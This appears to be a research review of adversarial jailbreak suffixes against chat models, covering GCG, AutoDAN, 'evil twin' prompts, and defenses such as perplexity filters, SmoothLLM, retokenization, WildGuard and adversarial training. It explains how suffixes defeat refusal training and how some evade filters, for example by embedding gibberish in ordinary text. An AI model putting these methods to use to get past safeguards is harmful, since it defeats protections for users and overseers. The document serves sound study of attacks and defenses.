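Zou and colleagues noticed that some of their suffixes weren't pure gibberish. One contains a half-readable request to repeat the user's first sentence along with "Sure", which is close to GCG's own objective, although the search began from an arbitrary string. Another fragment, which they describe as typical, has recognizable words about grammar and punctuation but no instruction that would explain its effect.

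They had the impression that structure of this kind was more common when the search combined several requests and several models, but they call the observation anecdotal and give no counts. A plausible reason is that a string that must work on several models can't depend on the peculiarities of one, but it can use plain English instructions, which every chatbot has learned to follow. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) cite a similar finding that, among prompts optimized to extract facts from models, those that transferred best between models contained a larger share of English words.

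### Searches that also reward fluency

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, made readability part of the objective. Their method writes the suffix from left to right, one token at a time, much as a language model writes a reply. If $x$ is the request, $s$ the suffix so far and $o$ the target opening, each candidate token $v$ gets the score

$$\lambda \log p(o \mid x, s, v) + \log p(v \mid x, s)$$

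The first term favors tokens that make the opening likely, as GCG does. The second favors tokens to which the model assigns a high probability given the preceding text, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Many words would read naturally after "a cup of", so the choice depends largely on the first term. Halfway through a word, usually only one continuation makes sense, so the choice depends on the second term.

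Liu and colleagues also used the name AutoDAN for a different attack, which modifies handwritten jailbreaks without using gradients. Zhu and colleagues' method starts with an empty suffix, so any strategy in the finished suffix comes from the search.

They compared it with GCG and with a version of GCG that penalizes improbable text. Each method tuned one suffix on a set of harmful requests, then tried it on new ones:

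| Model | Request alone | GCG | GCG with a fluency penalty | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4.0% | 96.4% | 86.9% | 88.0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 28.0% | 96.0% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 84.0% | 100% | 94.0% | 95.5% |

On Vicuna, the average perplexity of AutoDAN's suffixes corresponds to a log-perplexity of about 2.5, compared with 12.6 for GCG's. The median for ordinary user prompts was 4.8, so AutoDAN's readable suffixes were easier for a language model to predict than what people normally type. They still worked nearly as often as GCG's. When the search used only one request, AutoDAN's suffixes had a 77.6% success rate on new requests, compared with 44.0% for GCG's.

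These success rates are somewhat too high, because Zhu and colleagues counted any reply as a success if it didn't start with a standard refusal phrase. On a separate set of AutoDAN replies from Vicuna, this method gave a success rate of 97.0%, while labelling by hand gave 85.8%. The models were also easy to attack, and Pythia answered most of the requests without any suffix.

Llama-2-7B-Chat was harder to jailbreak. AutoDAN succeeded on the request it was tuned on in only 8–9% of cases until the researchers gave more weight to the jailbreak term. That raised success to 30.8% but made the suffixes much less readable, with a log-perplexity of about 6.6. GCG succeeded 33.3% of the time, but its standard deviation of 57.7 points matches one success in three runs, so the comparison is weak. GCG with the fluency penalty never succeeded. On the one well-defended model in the study, then, more readable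 suffixes succeeded less often. It is unclear whether this is due to the model or the search, because AutoDAN may miss readable suffixes that would work.

The readable suffixes also transferred better. When tuned on Vicuna-7B alone, AutoDAN's suffixes succeeded on 66.1% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 29.4% of requests to GPT-4, while GCG's succeeded on 16.7% and 0%. AutoDAN's rates were lower, at 56.8% and 10.5%, in a second set of replies labeled by hand. GCG had done better on both models in 2023, but with suffixes tuned on several models at once. One explanation for the readable suffixes' better transfer is that different chatbots interpret an English sentence much more similarly than they respond to a particular string of fragments.

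### What the readable suffixes told the model to do

Zhu and colleagues sorted the readable suffixes into two broad groups. Some moved the request to another setting, such as a fictional city, a foreign language or a piece of code. Others added detailed requirements for the answer, such as bullet points or quotations from a book that might not exist. People who write jailbreaks by hand use both strategies, although the search did not use any examples of them.

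The researchers link the first group to mismatched generalization, because safety training is unlikely to have covered such settings. They link the second to competing objectives, because a model that refuses also fails to follow detailed instructions. If they are right about the first group, ordinary English text can still be unlike anything in the safety training data, and perplexity would be a poor measure of that kind of unfamiliarity. The finding therefore contradicts the claim that suffixes work because their tokens are improbable, but not the broader claim that they exploit gaps in safety training.

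Both groups also change what the user is asking for. A model may answer a request for a scene in a story, for example, for reasons unrelated to why gibberish works. The detailed demands resemble the numbered-points suffix of Zhao and colleagues, which overcame most of Llama-2's refusals by imposing a format.

### Gibberish made of ordinary word pairs

A search can also avoid unusual token combinations without producing sentences. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues counted how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text. They restricted several attacks to strings whose pairs weren't too rare, and tested them on ten models with 300 harmful requests. They also measured each attack's computation, but the attacks stopped at different points, so the budgets weren't strictly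 equal.

The restriction lowered GCG's average success rate only from 28% to 24%. The drop was larger on Llama-2-7B, from 36% to 24%, and close to zero on most of the newer models. Even with the restriction, GCG did better on average than three attacks designed to produce fluent text. One of them, Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN, averaged 19% under the restriction and succeeded on at most 1% of requests to the two Llama-2 models. This is hard to reconcile with the *AutoDAN* paper by Zhu and colleagues, which describes such methods as highly successful on Llama-2. The safety instructions that Boreiko and colleagues put before every request may explain some of the difference.

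However, the limit was set leniently, to let through 99.9% of ordinary text. A string made entirely of common pairs can also be meaningless. For example, "of the", "the end" and "end up" are all common pairs, but "of the end up" isn't a phrase. The result shows that GCG seldom needs very rare pairs, but not that it can work without gibberish.

Another result suggests that the strangeness of a suffix depends on the model under attack. Boreiko and colleagues examined a random search that places its string inside a handwritten prompt. When the search was unrestricted, its successful strings for Llama-2-7B relied heavily on pairs that never occurred in the sample of text, while those for Llama-3.1-8B consisted mostly of more common pairs. The attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 97% of the time, though the handwritten prompt probably contributed to that rate. The researchers suspect that Meta had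 trained the newer model against gibberish. If so, that training may have made the model resist some gibberish strings but left it vulnerable to more ordinary ones.

### Gibberish that stands in for a plain prompt

These experiments show that a suffix can be readable. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) asked instead whether gibberish can do the job of readable text. They took ordinary prompts, such as a request to describe how stars form, and used GCG to look for strings with the same effect on the model. They call such a string an evil twin.

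Two prompts have the same effect if the model gives the same answers with the same probabilities after each. For an original prompt $p^{*}$ and a twin $p$, the researchers measured the difference as

$$d(p^{*} \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid p^{*})}\left[\log P(y \mid p^{*}) - \log P(y \mid p)\right]$$

where $y$ is an answer that the model gives to the original prompt. They estimated it by sampling answers and checking how probable each one was after the twin. A value of zero means that the prompts are interchangeable.

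For comparison, GPT-4 guessed the prompt from the sampled answers. Its guess for the star prompt was a sensible question about what leads to new stars, with a difference of 16.3. The twin consisted mostly of word fragments but had a difference of only 4.4. These differences are in natural logarithms, so a typical answer to the original prompt was about 80 times less probable after the twin than after the original, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question.

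That comparison favors the twins, because the search minimized this measure directly and GPT-4 didn't. A paraphrase can mean the same thing to a person and still change the wording of the answer a great deal. The starting point also mattered. A search that began with GPT-4's guess beat that guess on 92% of 100 prompts, but one that began with arbitrary tokens beat it on only 54%.

Melamed and colleagues also tried to make the twins more readable by penalizing improbable text. The resulting prompts were more fluent, but about 70% of the time they matched the original less well than the unpenalized twins did. In a separate test, they removed the tokens that didn't appear in a body of English text, nearly half of the model's 32,000, which made no significant difference to the match. Foreign scripts and odd symbols therefore weren't necessary, although freedom from normal word order seems to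 have helped.

The twins transferred well to other models. The researchers gave 100 twins tuned on Vicuna-7B to other chatbots, and GPT-4 rated how faithfully each reply answered the original prompt. Replies got the top rating for 71 twins on Vicuna-7B itself, 75 on Google's Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4, 54 on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and 36 on its Claude 3 Haiku. By contrast, GCG's jailbreak suffixes hardly ever worked on Claude 2 in 2023. Gibberish that replaces a harmless prompt therefore seems to transfer more readily than gibberish that breaks refusals, perhaps because it has no refusal to overcome.

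The searches that produced these twins began with GPT-4's readable guess, and many twins keep words from the topic, such as "stars". They may also transfer because another model could guess the request from those words. But visible words probably don't explain the whole effect, since in tests by Duan and colleagues, optimized gibberish was more useful to models than shuffled text containing all the original words.

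Duan and colleagues also found that models could read some gibberish before chat training. Given eight worked examples, two pretrained models solved 38% and 42% of arithmetic problems written in gibberish, compared with 71% and 87% of the readable versions. This ability evidently comes from pretraining, as mismatched generalization requires.

### Taking gibberish prompts apart

If gibberish carries meaning, changing one token should change the output in a way that makes sense. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested this on 208 short prompts, each optimized to make Pythia-6.9B continue with a particular phrase or sentence. They removed tokens, tried each of the 10,000 most common tokens as replacements, and shuffled the token order.

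About three quarters of the prompts could lose at least one token without changing the output, and these lost an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens. Some of the remaining tokens were fillers, which couldn't be removed but could be swapped for hundreds of unrelated tokens. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". In one prompt full of fragments, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. At least in such cases, the model was combining the meanings of separate tokens.

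The evidence for this across the whole set is much weaker than the example suggests. When a swap changed exactly one word of the output, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance. These cases made up only about 3% of the total.

The prompt's last token mattered most. It was almost never removable, and it usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the continuation, while most pairs inside the prompt never occurred in the training data. An adversarial suffix can't work in quite the same way, because the template tokens come between it and the reply.

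Ordinary prompts behaved similarly. Rakotonirina and colleagues could remove 61% of the tokens from natural sentences without changing what the model wrote next, and the last token again mattered most. They conclude that gibberish prompts exploit the way language models normally process text. On this account, the models rely much more on a few keywords and the end of the prompt than on grammar.

An earlier test by Melamed and colleagues seems to contradict the idea of fillers. When they replaced single tokens with a placeholder for an unknown word, the effect of evil twins generally changed more than that of natural prompts, and few of the evil twins' tokens were dispensable. But the placeholder is itself an unusual token and may have disrupted the model's output. Rakotonirina and colleagues checked whether any common token would do, which is a fairer test of whether a position needs a specific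 token.

This may apply only partly to jailbreaks. Most of the models Rakotonirina and colleagues tested had no chat training. For the one that did, OLMo-7B-Instruct, only 27% of the prompts had a token that could be removed. Real jailbreak suffixes also seem to contain little padding, since *Mask-GCG* could remove only a few percent of their tokens.

### Translating suffixes into English

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) tried to recover the meaning of GCG suffixes by having Vicuna spell-check, paraphrase or summarize prompts that contained them. This produced readable instructions, which might be what the suffixes meant to the model, or Vicuna might have invented them.

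To find out, they took two prompts with the same harmful request but different suffixes. They showed participants the rewritten versions of both prompts, along with the reply to one of the originals, and asked which version matched the reply. Participants were right 62% of the time for spelling correction, 68% for summaries and 74% for paraphrases, compared with 50% for guessing. Since the request was the same in both prompts, the suffixes must have contributed something that showed up in both the rewritten instruction and the reply.

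What the English paraphrase preserves from the suffix may not be what broke the refusal. If a suffix contained the word "poem", the paraphrase might mention a poem and the reply might rhyme, even if other tokens had stopped the model from refusing. The paper also proposes this kind of paraphrasing as a defense. If the defense works, the paraphrase breaks refusals less often than the original suffix, so paraphrasing must remove part of what made the suffix effective.

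### The same effect by different routes

If a readable suffix works as well as gibberish, then gibberish isn't necessary for a jailbreak, but the two may still work in different ways. A suffix that turns the request into fiction may succeed because the model responds to the request as fiction, while a GCG suffix on the same model may succeed by drawing attention away from the request. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes dominated the template tokens in Gemma-2-2B more strongly than other kinds of suffix did, which gives some reason to expect such a difference.

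A readable suffix doesn't necessarily work because of its meaning. AutoDAN chooses each token partly for its effect on the target opening, so a sentence that reads naturally could still depend on a few exact tokens. Gibberish may also carry meaning for a model. The evil twins look like noise but still convey a topic to several models, though none of these strings had to overcome a refusal.

Similar outputs aren't enough to settle this, because two prompts can lead to much the same answer through different internal states. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) made evil twins for 17 small open models and trained a simple classifier to tell twins from the original prompts using only a few of the model's activations. The classifier was highly accurate, even though the model gave similar answers to both. In the chat models, the internal predictions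 after a twin and after its original were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few.

But different states don't prove different mechanisms either. In most layers, switching off the activations that best separated the two groups affected the twins about as much as the natural prompts. Classifiers trained the same way did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from random ones, so strangeness alone doesn't seem to explain why the twins were easy to detect.

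### An experiment to separate them

A direct test would use jailbreaks and change the model's processing as well as measure it. Researchers could run GCG and a fluency-rewarding search on the same safety-trained model and harmful requests, with equal computation and the same maximum suffix length. As controls, they would use random strings and irrelevant sentences of equal length. They should compare the two kinds of suffix only on requests where both succeed, because otherwise the kind that succeeds more often would show less activity along the refusal direction for that reason alone.

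The simplest step would be to paraphrase each readable suffix several times and test the paraphrases. If the suffix works as an instruction or role-play, most paraphrases should work too. If the paraphrases fail about as often as irrelevant sentences do, the exact tokens matter more than the meaning. The same test could be applied to gibberish suffixes using translations like those in the semantic smoothing paper, although a failure might only mean that the translation was bad.

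The researchers would then prefill the same opening for both kinds of suffix and measure the refusal direction and the attention from the template tokens. They could also weaken the strongest contributions from the user's message to those tokens, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did. If this stopped the gibberish suffixes but not most of the readable ones, the two kinds would rely on different mechanisms. If it stopped both, and paraphrasing also broke the readable ones, the readable suffixes would probably work much like the gibberish ones.

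## What perplexity filters reveal about the cause

Perplexity filters, the simplest defense against adversarial suffixes, block text that looks like gibberish, and they catch nearly every suffix that ordinary GCG finds. This shows that the suffixes are strange text, but it doesn't show that they defeat refusal because they are strange, as the unfamiliar-text view holds. Defenses that alter the suffix or retrain the model give better evidence about the cause, because the change in the attack's success shows what it depended on.

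### How a filter scores a prompt

A perplexity filter runs a language model over the incoming prompt $X$ and computes the log-perplexity, the average surprise per token:

$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(X) = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i=1}^{|X|} \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

Here $|X|$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. A whole-prompt filter blocks the prompt if this average exceeds a threshold. A windowed filter cuts the prompt into short stretches, scores each one, and blocks the prompt if any score exceeds the threshold.

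The difference matters when the rest of the prompt is long. Suppose ordinary text scores 4.1 per token and a 20-token suffix scores 11.7, close to the averages Cherepanova and Zou measured on Llama-2-7B. After 30 tokens of ordinary text, the average for the whole prompt is (30 × 4.1 + 20 × 11.7) / 50, or about 7.1. After 480 tokens, it is about 4.4, barely above ordinary text. A window that covers only the suffix gives 11.7 in both cases. The example ignores how the preceding text can make a token more or less surprising.

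Boreiko and colleagues point out that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable, so a threshold that suits one model may be wrong for another.

### Early results

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on GCG suffixes with five open chatbots. They set each threshold at the highest score of any plain AdvBench request, so all of those requests passed. The windowed filter caught essentially every suffix, and the whole-prompt filter missed about 1% on one chatbot.

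The filters also blocked ordinary instructions. On average, the whole-prompt filter blocked 6% of them and the windowed filter 9%, and on Guanaco the windowed filter blocked 16%. Jain and colleagues consider these rates too high for a filter that rejects prompts outright, but suggest that the filters could select prompts for closer checking.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG prompts and 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a log-perplexity above 6.9. But some ordinary prompts had higher perplexity than the GCG prompts, by up to a factor of ten. Code, mathematics, foreign languages and misspellings raised perplexity, and many of the prompts with the highest perplexity were very short. A GCG prompt can't be very short, because it contains a full request and a suffix. Alon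 and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. In their test, it caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts but none of 23 jailbreaks written by people.

Unusual text is evidently common in everyday use, and a single typo can be enough to make a perplexity filter flag a harmless sentence. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), adding one letter to the last word of "This film is good" raises its log-perplexity under GPT-2 from 4.9 to almost 7.0, just above 6.9, the best single threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found.

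### Unusual strings and effective ones

A perplexity filter that catches every GCG suffix shows only that these suffixes are unusual. It should block random strings just as readily, but models usually still refuse a harmful request when a random string is added to it, so high perplexity is not enough to make a suffix work.

Improbable text could still be necessary for a suffix to work, and one result from Jain and colleagues seemed to suggest that it was. When they changed the search to favor low perplexity as well as the target opening, the attack's success rate soon fell to that of requests without a suffix. This may be because suffixes need improbable text, or because GCG is bad at pursuing two goals at once, which is how Jain and colleagues explain it.

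The readable suffixes that Zhu and colleagues found for Vicuna-7B support the second explanation. They worked nearly as well as GCG's and would pass a perplexity filter that let most users' prompts through. A suffix therefore doesn't need high perplexity to work, at least on a weakly defended model.

Researchers studying image classifiers had already made a similar mistake. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images, which assumed that such images differ fundamentally from natural ones. They defeated all ten with attacks designed around the detectors, and many of the methods failed even against attackers who knew nothing about them. They concluded that the properties researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. High perplexity likewise seems to be a by-product of one way of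 searching for suffixes.

An attacker can slightly adjust thousands of pixels in an image, which leaves plenty of room to evade a detector while also fooling the classifier. A suffix has only a few tokens, and GCG failed to find suffixes that both passed the filter and jailbroke the model. Perplexity filters may therefore make attacks harder than the image detectors did, but that difficulty would come from the search and wouldn't explain how a suffix affects refusal.

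### Paraphrasing and retokenization

Jain and colleagues also tested two defenses that change the prompt before the chatbot reads it. In the first, GPT-3.5 paraphrased the whole prompt. In the second, called retokenization, the software randomly split some tokens into smaller pieces, so the chatbot received exactly the same characters as a different series of tokens. The attack success rates were:

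| Chatbot | Suffix, prompt unchanged | Suffix, prompt paraphrased | Suffix, prompt retokenized | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 52% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 52% | 31% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect, but this doesn't show whether the suffix had worked through its meaning or its exact tokens, because the paraphrase usually preserved neither. GPT-3.5 usually left the gibberish out, so the chatbot received an ordinary harmful request. Sometimes GPT-3.5 refused to paraphrase the request. Paraphrasing also made the answers to harmless instructions worse, by about 10% on Vicuna.

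Retokenization is more informative because it changes how the prompt is split into tokens but leaves every character in place. The unusual splits make the prompt stranger, if anything, so if the strong version of the unfamiliar-text view were right, the attack should work at least as well. But success fell by a third on Vicuna and by nearly half on Guanaco, so much of the suffix's effect must depend on particular tokens. Some attacks still succeeded, but that doesn't show that the rest of the effect is independent of particular tokens, because random splitting leaves some tokens whole.

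Retokenization can damage the suffix, but it can also weaken refusal by splitting the tokens of the harmful request. Without a suffix, it raised Vicuna's rate of harmful answers from 6% to 11%. This increase is small but consistent with the results of *Adversarial Tokenization*.

Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) observed a similar dependence on tokens in a much larger model. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, they tested spotlighting, a defense that inserts marker tokens into untrusted text at short intervals and tells the model not to follow instructions there. They found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attacker's text. But they studied prompt injection, and much of the attackers' text was readable.

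### Random changes and a vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) presents a defense based on the observation that suffixes tend to stop working when a few characters change. The defense makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a small share of the characters in each. The chatbot answers every copy, a judge labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the user receives an answer with the more common label.

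If $\alpha$ is the probability that a changed copy doesn't produce a harmful answer, and $N$ is an odd number of copies, the defense succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^{t} (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

If 80% of changed copies are safe, a majority vote among five of them gives a safe result 94% of the time. If only 30% are safe, the vote lowers the rate of safe results from 30% to 16%. Voting therefore helps when a few random changes usually stop the attack, but weakens the defense when they usually don't.

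Random character changes easily break GCG suffixes. Without SmoothLLM, the suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama-2. When SmoothLLM randomly replaced characters in more than six copies of the prompt, success fell below 1% on both. It only halved the success of PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting a request in plain English until another answers it. SmoothLLM also made the models less capable, since it changes harmless prompts too. In one configuration, Llama-2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

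To calculate how many copies SmoothLLM needs, Robey and colleagues assumed that a suffix always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found a more gradual decline. For $k$ randomly chosen characters in GCG suffixes on Llama-2, they fitted the success rate as

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

On this curve, the success rate falls from about 30% with no changes to about 15% with two and 2% with ten. Apart from the small constant, each additional change breaks about 31% of the attacks that still work. Each suffix could still have a sharp breaking point, because averaging over suffixes with different breaking points would also produce a smooth curve.

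Kumarappan and Mehrotra also replaced blocks of adjacent characters. Each additional character then broke only about 11% of the remaining attacks, probably because adjacent characters often belong to the same token. The Llama-2 suffixes of Robey and colleagues averaged 95 characters, or about five per token if they had the usual 20 tokens, so a block of ten characters would damage about three tokens. Ignoring the constants in the fitted curves, ten adjacent changes do about as much harm as three scattered ones. This suggests that the number of damaged tokens matters more than the number of changed characters. However, the fits are rough. With no changes, the two curves should give the same success rate, but they give about 30% and 21%.

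Suffixes lose their effect when a few characters are randomly replaced, even though the text is still gibberish. This is more evidence against the strong version of the unfamiliar-text view, but it doesn't favor either of the other two explanations. GCG chooses each token for its effect in combination with the rest, so changing a few could make the opening less likely or destroy a pattern that the model responds to.

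Suffixes look more fragile than adversarial images, but the comparison is uneven. According to Robey and colleagues, defenses that average over noisy copies of an image need hundreds or thousands of copies, while SmoothLLM typically uses at most 20. However, slight noise leaves most of an image's alteration in place, while changing a character in a suffix replaces at least one whole token. Covering part of the altered image would be a fairer comparison, and images might then look fragile too. The difference in copies therefore may not mean that suffixes exploit the quirks of one model, as the more fragile images tested by Crawford and colleagues did.

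### Later evaluations

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defenses on 100 harmful requests. The table below shows attack success rates for GCG and for Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN, which modifies handwritten jailbreaks. WildGuard is a separate language model that classifies text, here the user's prompt, as harmful or harmless.

| Chatbot and attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | WildGuard |
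|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GCG | 28% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN | 61% | 61% | 60% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B, GCG | 7% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, AutoDAN | 29% | 29% | 7% | 4% |
| Vicuna-13B, GCG | 71% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B, AutoDAN | 49% | 49% | 46% | 0% |

The perplexity filter stopped most GCG attacks but had no effect on AutoDAN's. This confirms that a jailbreak doesn't have to look strange, but a long handwritten scenario may succeed for reasons unrelated to suffixes. Zhu and colleagues' short, readable suffixes are therefore better evidence on whether a suffix has to be unusual.

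A prompt can pass the filter without being readable. The filter also failed to stop JSAA, a random search that succeeded 77–94% of the time with or without it. JSAA appears to be the attack that Boreiko and colleagues examined, in which the optimized string sits inside a handwritten prompt. If so, the ordinary text probably lowered the average perplexity enough for the gibberish to pass, as in the 480-token example.

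WildGuard reads the same prompt as the chatbot, suffix included, and it still classified nearly all of the requests as harmful. GCG suffixes evidently don't disguise a request from language models in general. This agrees with evidence from Yin and colleagues that the attacked model itself often still detects the harm. The WildGuard result also suggests that the suffixes prevent refusal partly through something specific to the attacked model, although a suffix optimized against both models might have worked on both. Llama Guard was less effective than WildGuard. When it read the prompts, the five attacks in the study still succeeded 26% of the time on average.

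Tests against standard attacks tend to overstate how well a defense works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defenses, including some based on training, and bypassed all 12, most with success rates above 90%.

Shi and colleagues at Google tested a perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0 with the threshold set to block 1% of harmless material, and the best prompt injection still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Paraphrasing helped only slightly. On the earlier Gemini 1.5 Flash, the filter had caught 75% of the injections made of random-looking tokens without any false alarms, but it did poorly against readable ones. Google trained Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, to ignore injected instructions, and uses this training alongside guardrails around the model.

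### Training against the attacks

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks paired with correct responses, also tests the explanations. If suffixes exploit a gap in safety training, examples that fill the gap should protect the model with little loss of ability. If they exploit non-robust features, the model has to stop using patterns that help it on ordinary inputs, so it should lose some ability. Image classifiers do usually lose accuracy when developers train them this way.

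Jain and colleagues tried a version of this. Finding enough suffixes to train on would have taken too much computation, so they used harmful prompts written by people instead. After training, their model still answered about 90% of harmful requests with no suffix attached. It had barely learned to refuse, so its failure against suffixes is unsurprising and doesn't settle the question.

Du and colleagues propose a defense called TrapSuffix, which trains a model on harmful requests followed by random strings, some containing special "trap" tokens. After this training, GCG produced nine jailbreaks in 300 attempts across the three chatbots, down from 106. They report a lower success rate because they count a jailbreak as stopped if its suffix contains a trap token, which makes it traceable. The training included no GCG suffixes, so the drop is roughly what the unfamiliar-text view predicts.

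But the training is also designed to mislead the attacker's search, by making the loss fall for strings that don't lead to harmful answers. GCG may have failed because the misleading loss kept it from finding suffixes that work, not because the model had learned to refuse whatever string follows a request. Another suffix attack, designed to transfer between models, still produced 91 jailbreaks from 300 attempts, down from 208. Testing suffixes found on the original chatbots against the retrained ones would help separate the two effects, since a misleading loss can't stop a suffix that has already been found.

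The Gemini study has the clearest results on whether protection extends to new attacks. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful injections paired with safe responses, then ran their searches again on the new model. These are the success rates for the search that produced random-looking tokens and for the more effective of two searches that wrote readable instructions:

| Scenario | Random-looking tokens, Gemini 2.0 | Random-looking tokens, Gemini 2.5 | Readable instructions, Gemini 2.0 | Readable instructions, Gemini 2.5 |
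|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in the training data) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Calendar (not in the training data) | 98.6% | 0% | 100% | 94.6% |

Protection against gibberish carried over to a scenario left out of training, while protection against the strongest readable attack hardly did. This fits the idea that a model's vulnerability to gibberish is largely a gap in its training. Gibberish may also be an easy category to learn, since it is nearly always safe to ignore in an email. Dealing with suffixes that way makes a chatbot less useful. The version of Zephyr that Vega and colleagues tested refused harmless questions when they were followed by random strings.

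The protection extended to new strings and a new scenario, but the test didn't show that it extended to new kinds of attack, because the training data came from the same search methods as the test. Reusing old attacks would have overstated the protection. In a broader set of scenarios, injections that succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, while new searches using readable text succeeded much more often. Gemini 2.5 also differs from Gemini 2.0 in other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater capability made the readable attacks harder to stop, since models that follow instructions better can also be easier to attack with instructions.

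Google found no noticeable loss of ability from training Gemini 2.5 Flash to ignore instructions in emails. The model matched other leading models on a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by people's preferences. This is only slight evidence against the non-robust features view, because nobody compared the model with an otherwise identical one that had not received the training, and a leaderboard score could hide a small loss. Ignoring instructions in an email is also a different task from deciding which requests to refuse. If suffixes exploit patterns that help a chatbot make that decision, removing those patterns should mainly affect its refusals. The chatbot would turn down more harmless requests or answer more harmful ones, and general tests of ability would largely miss the change.
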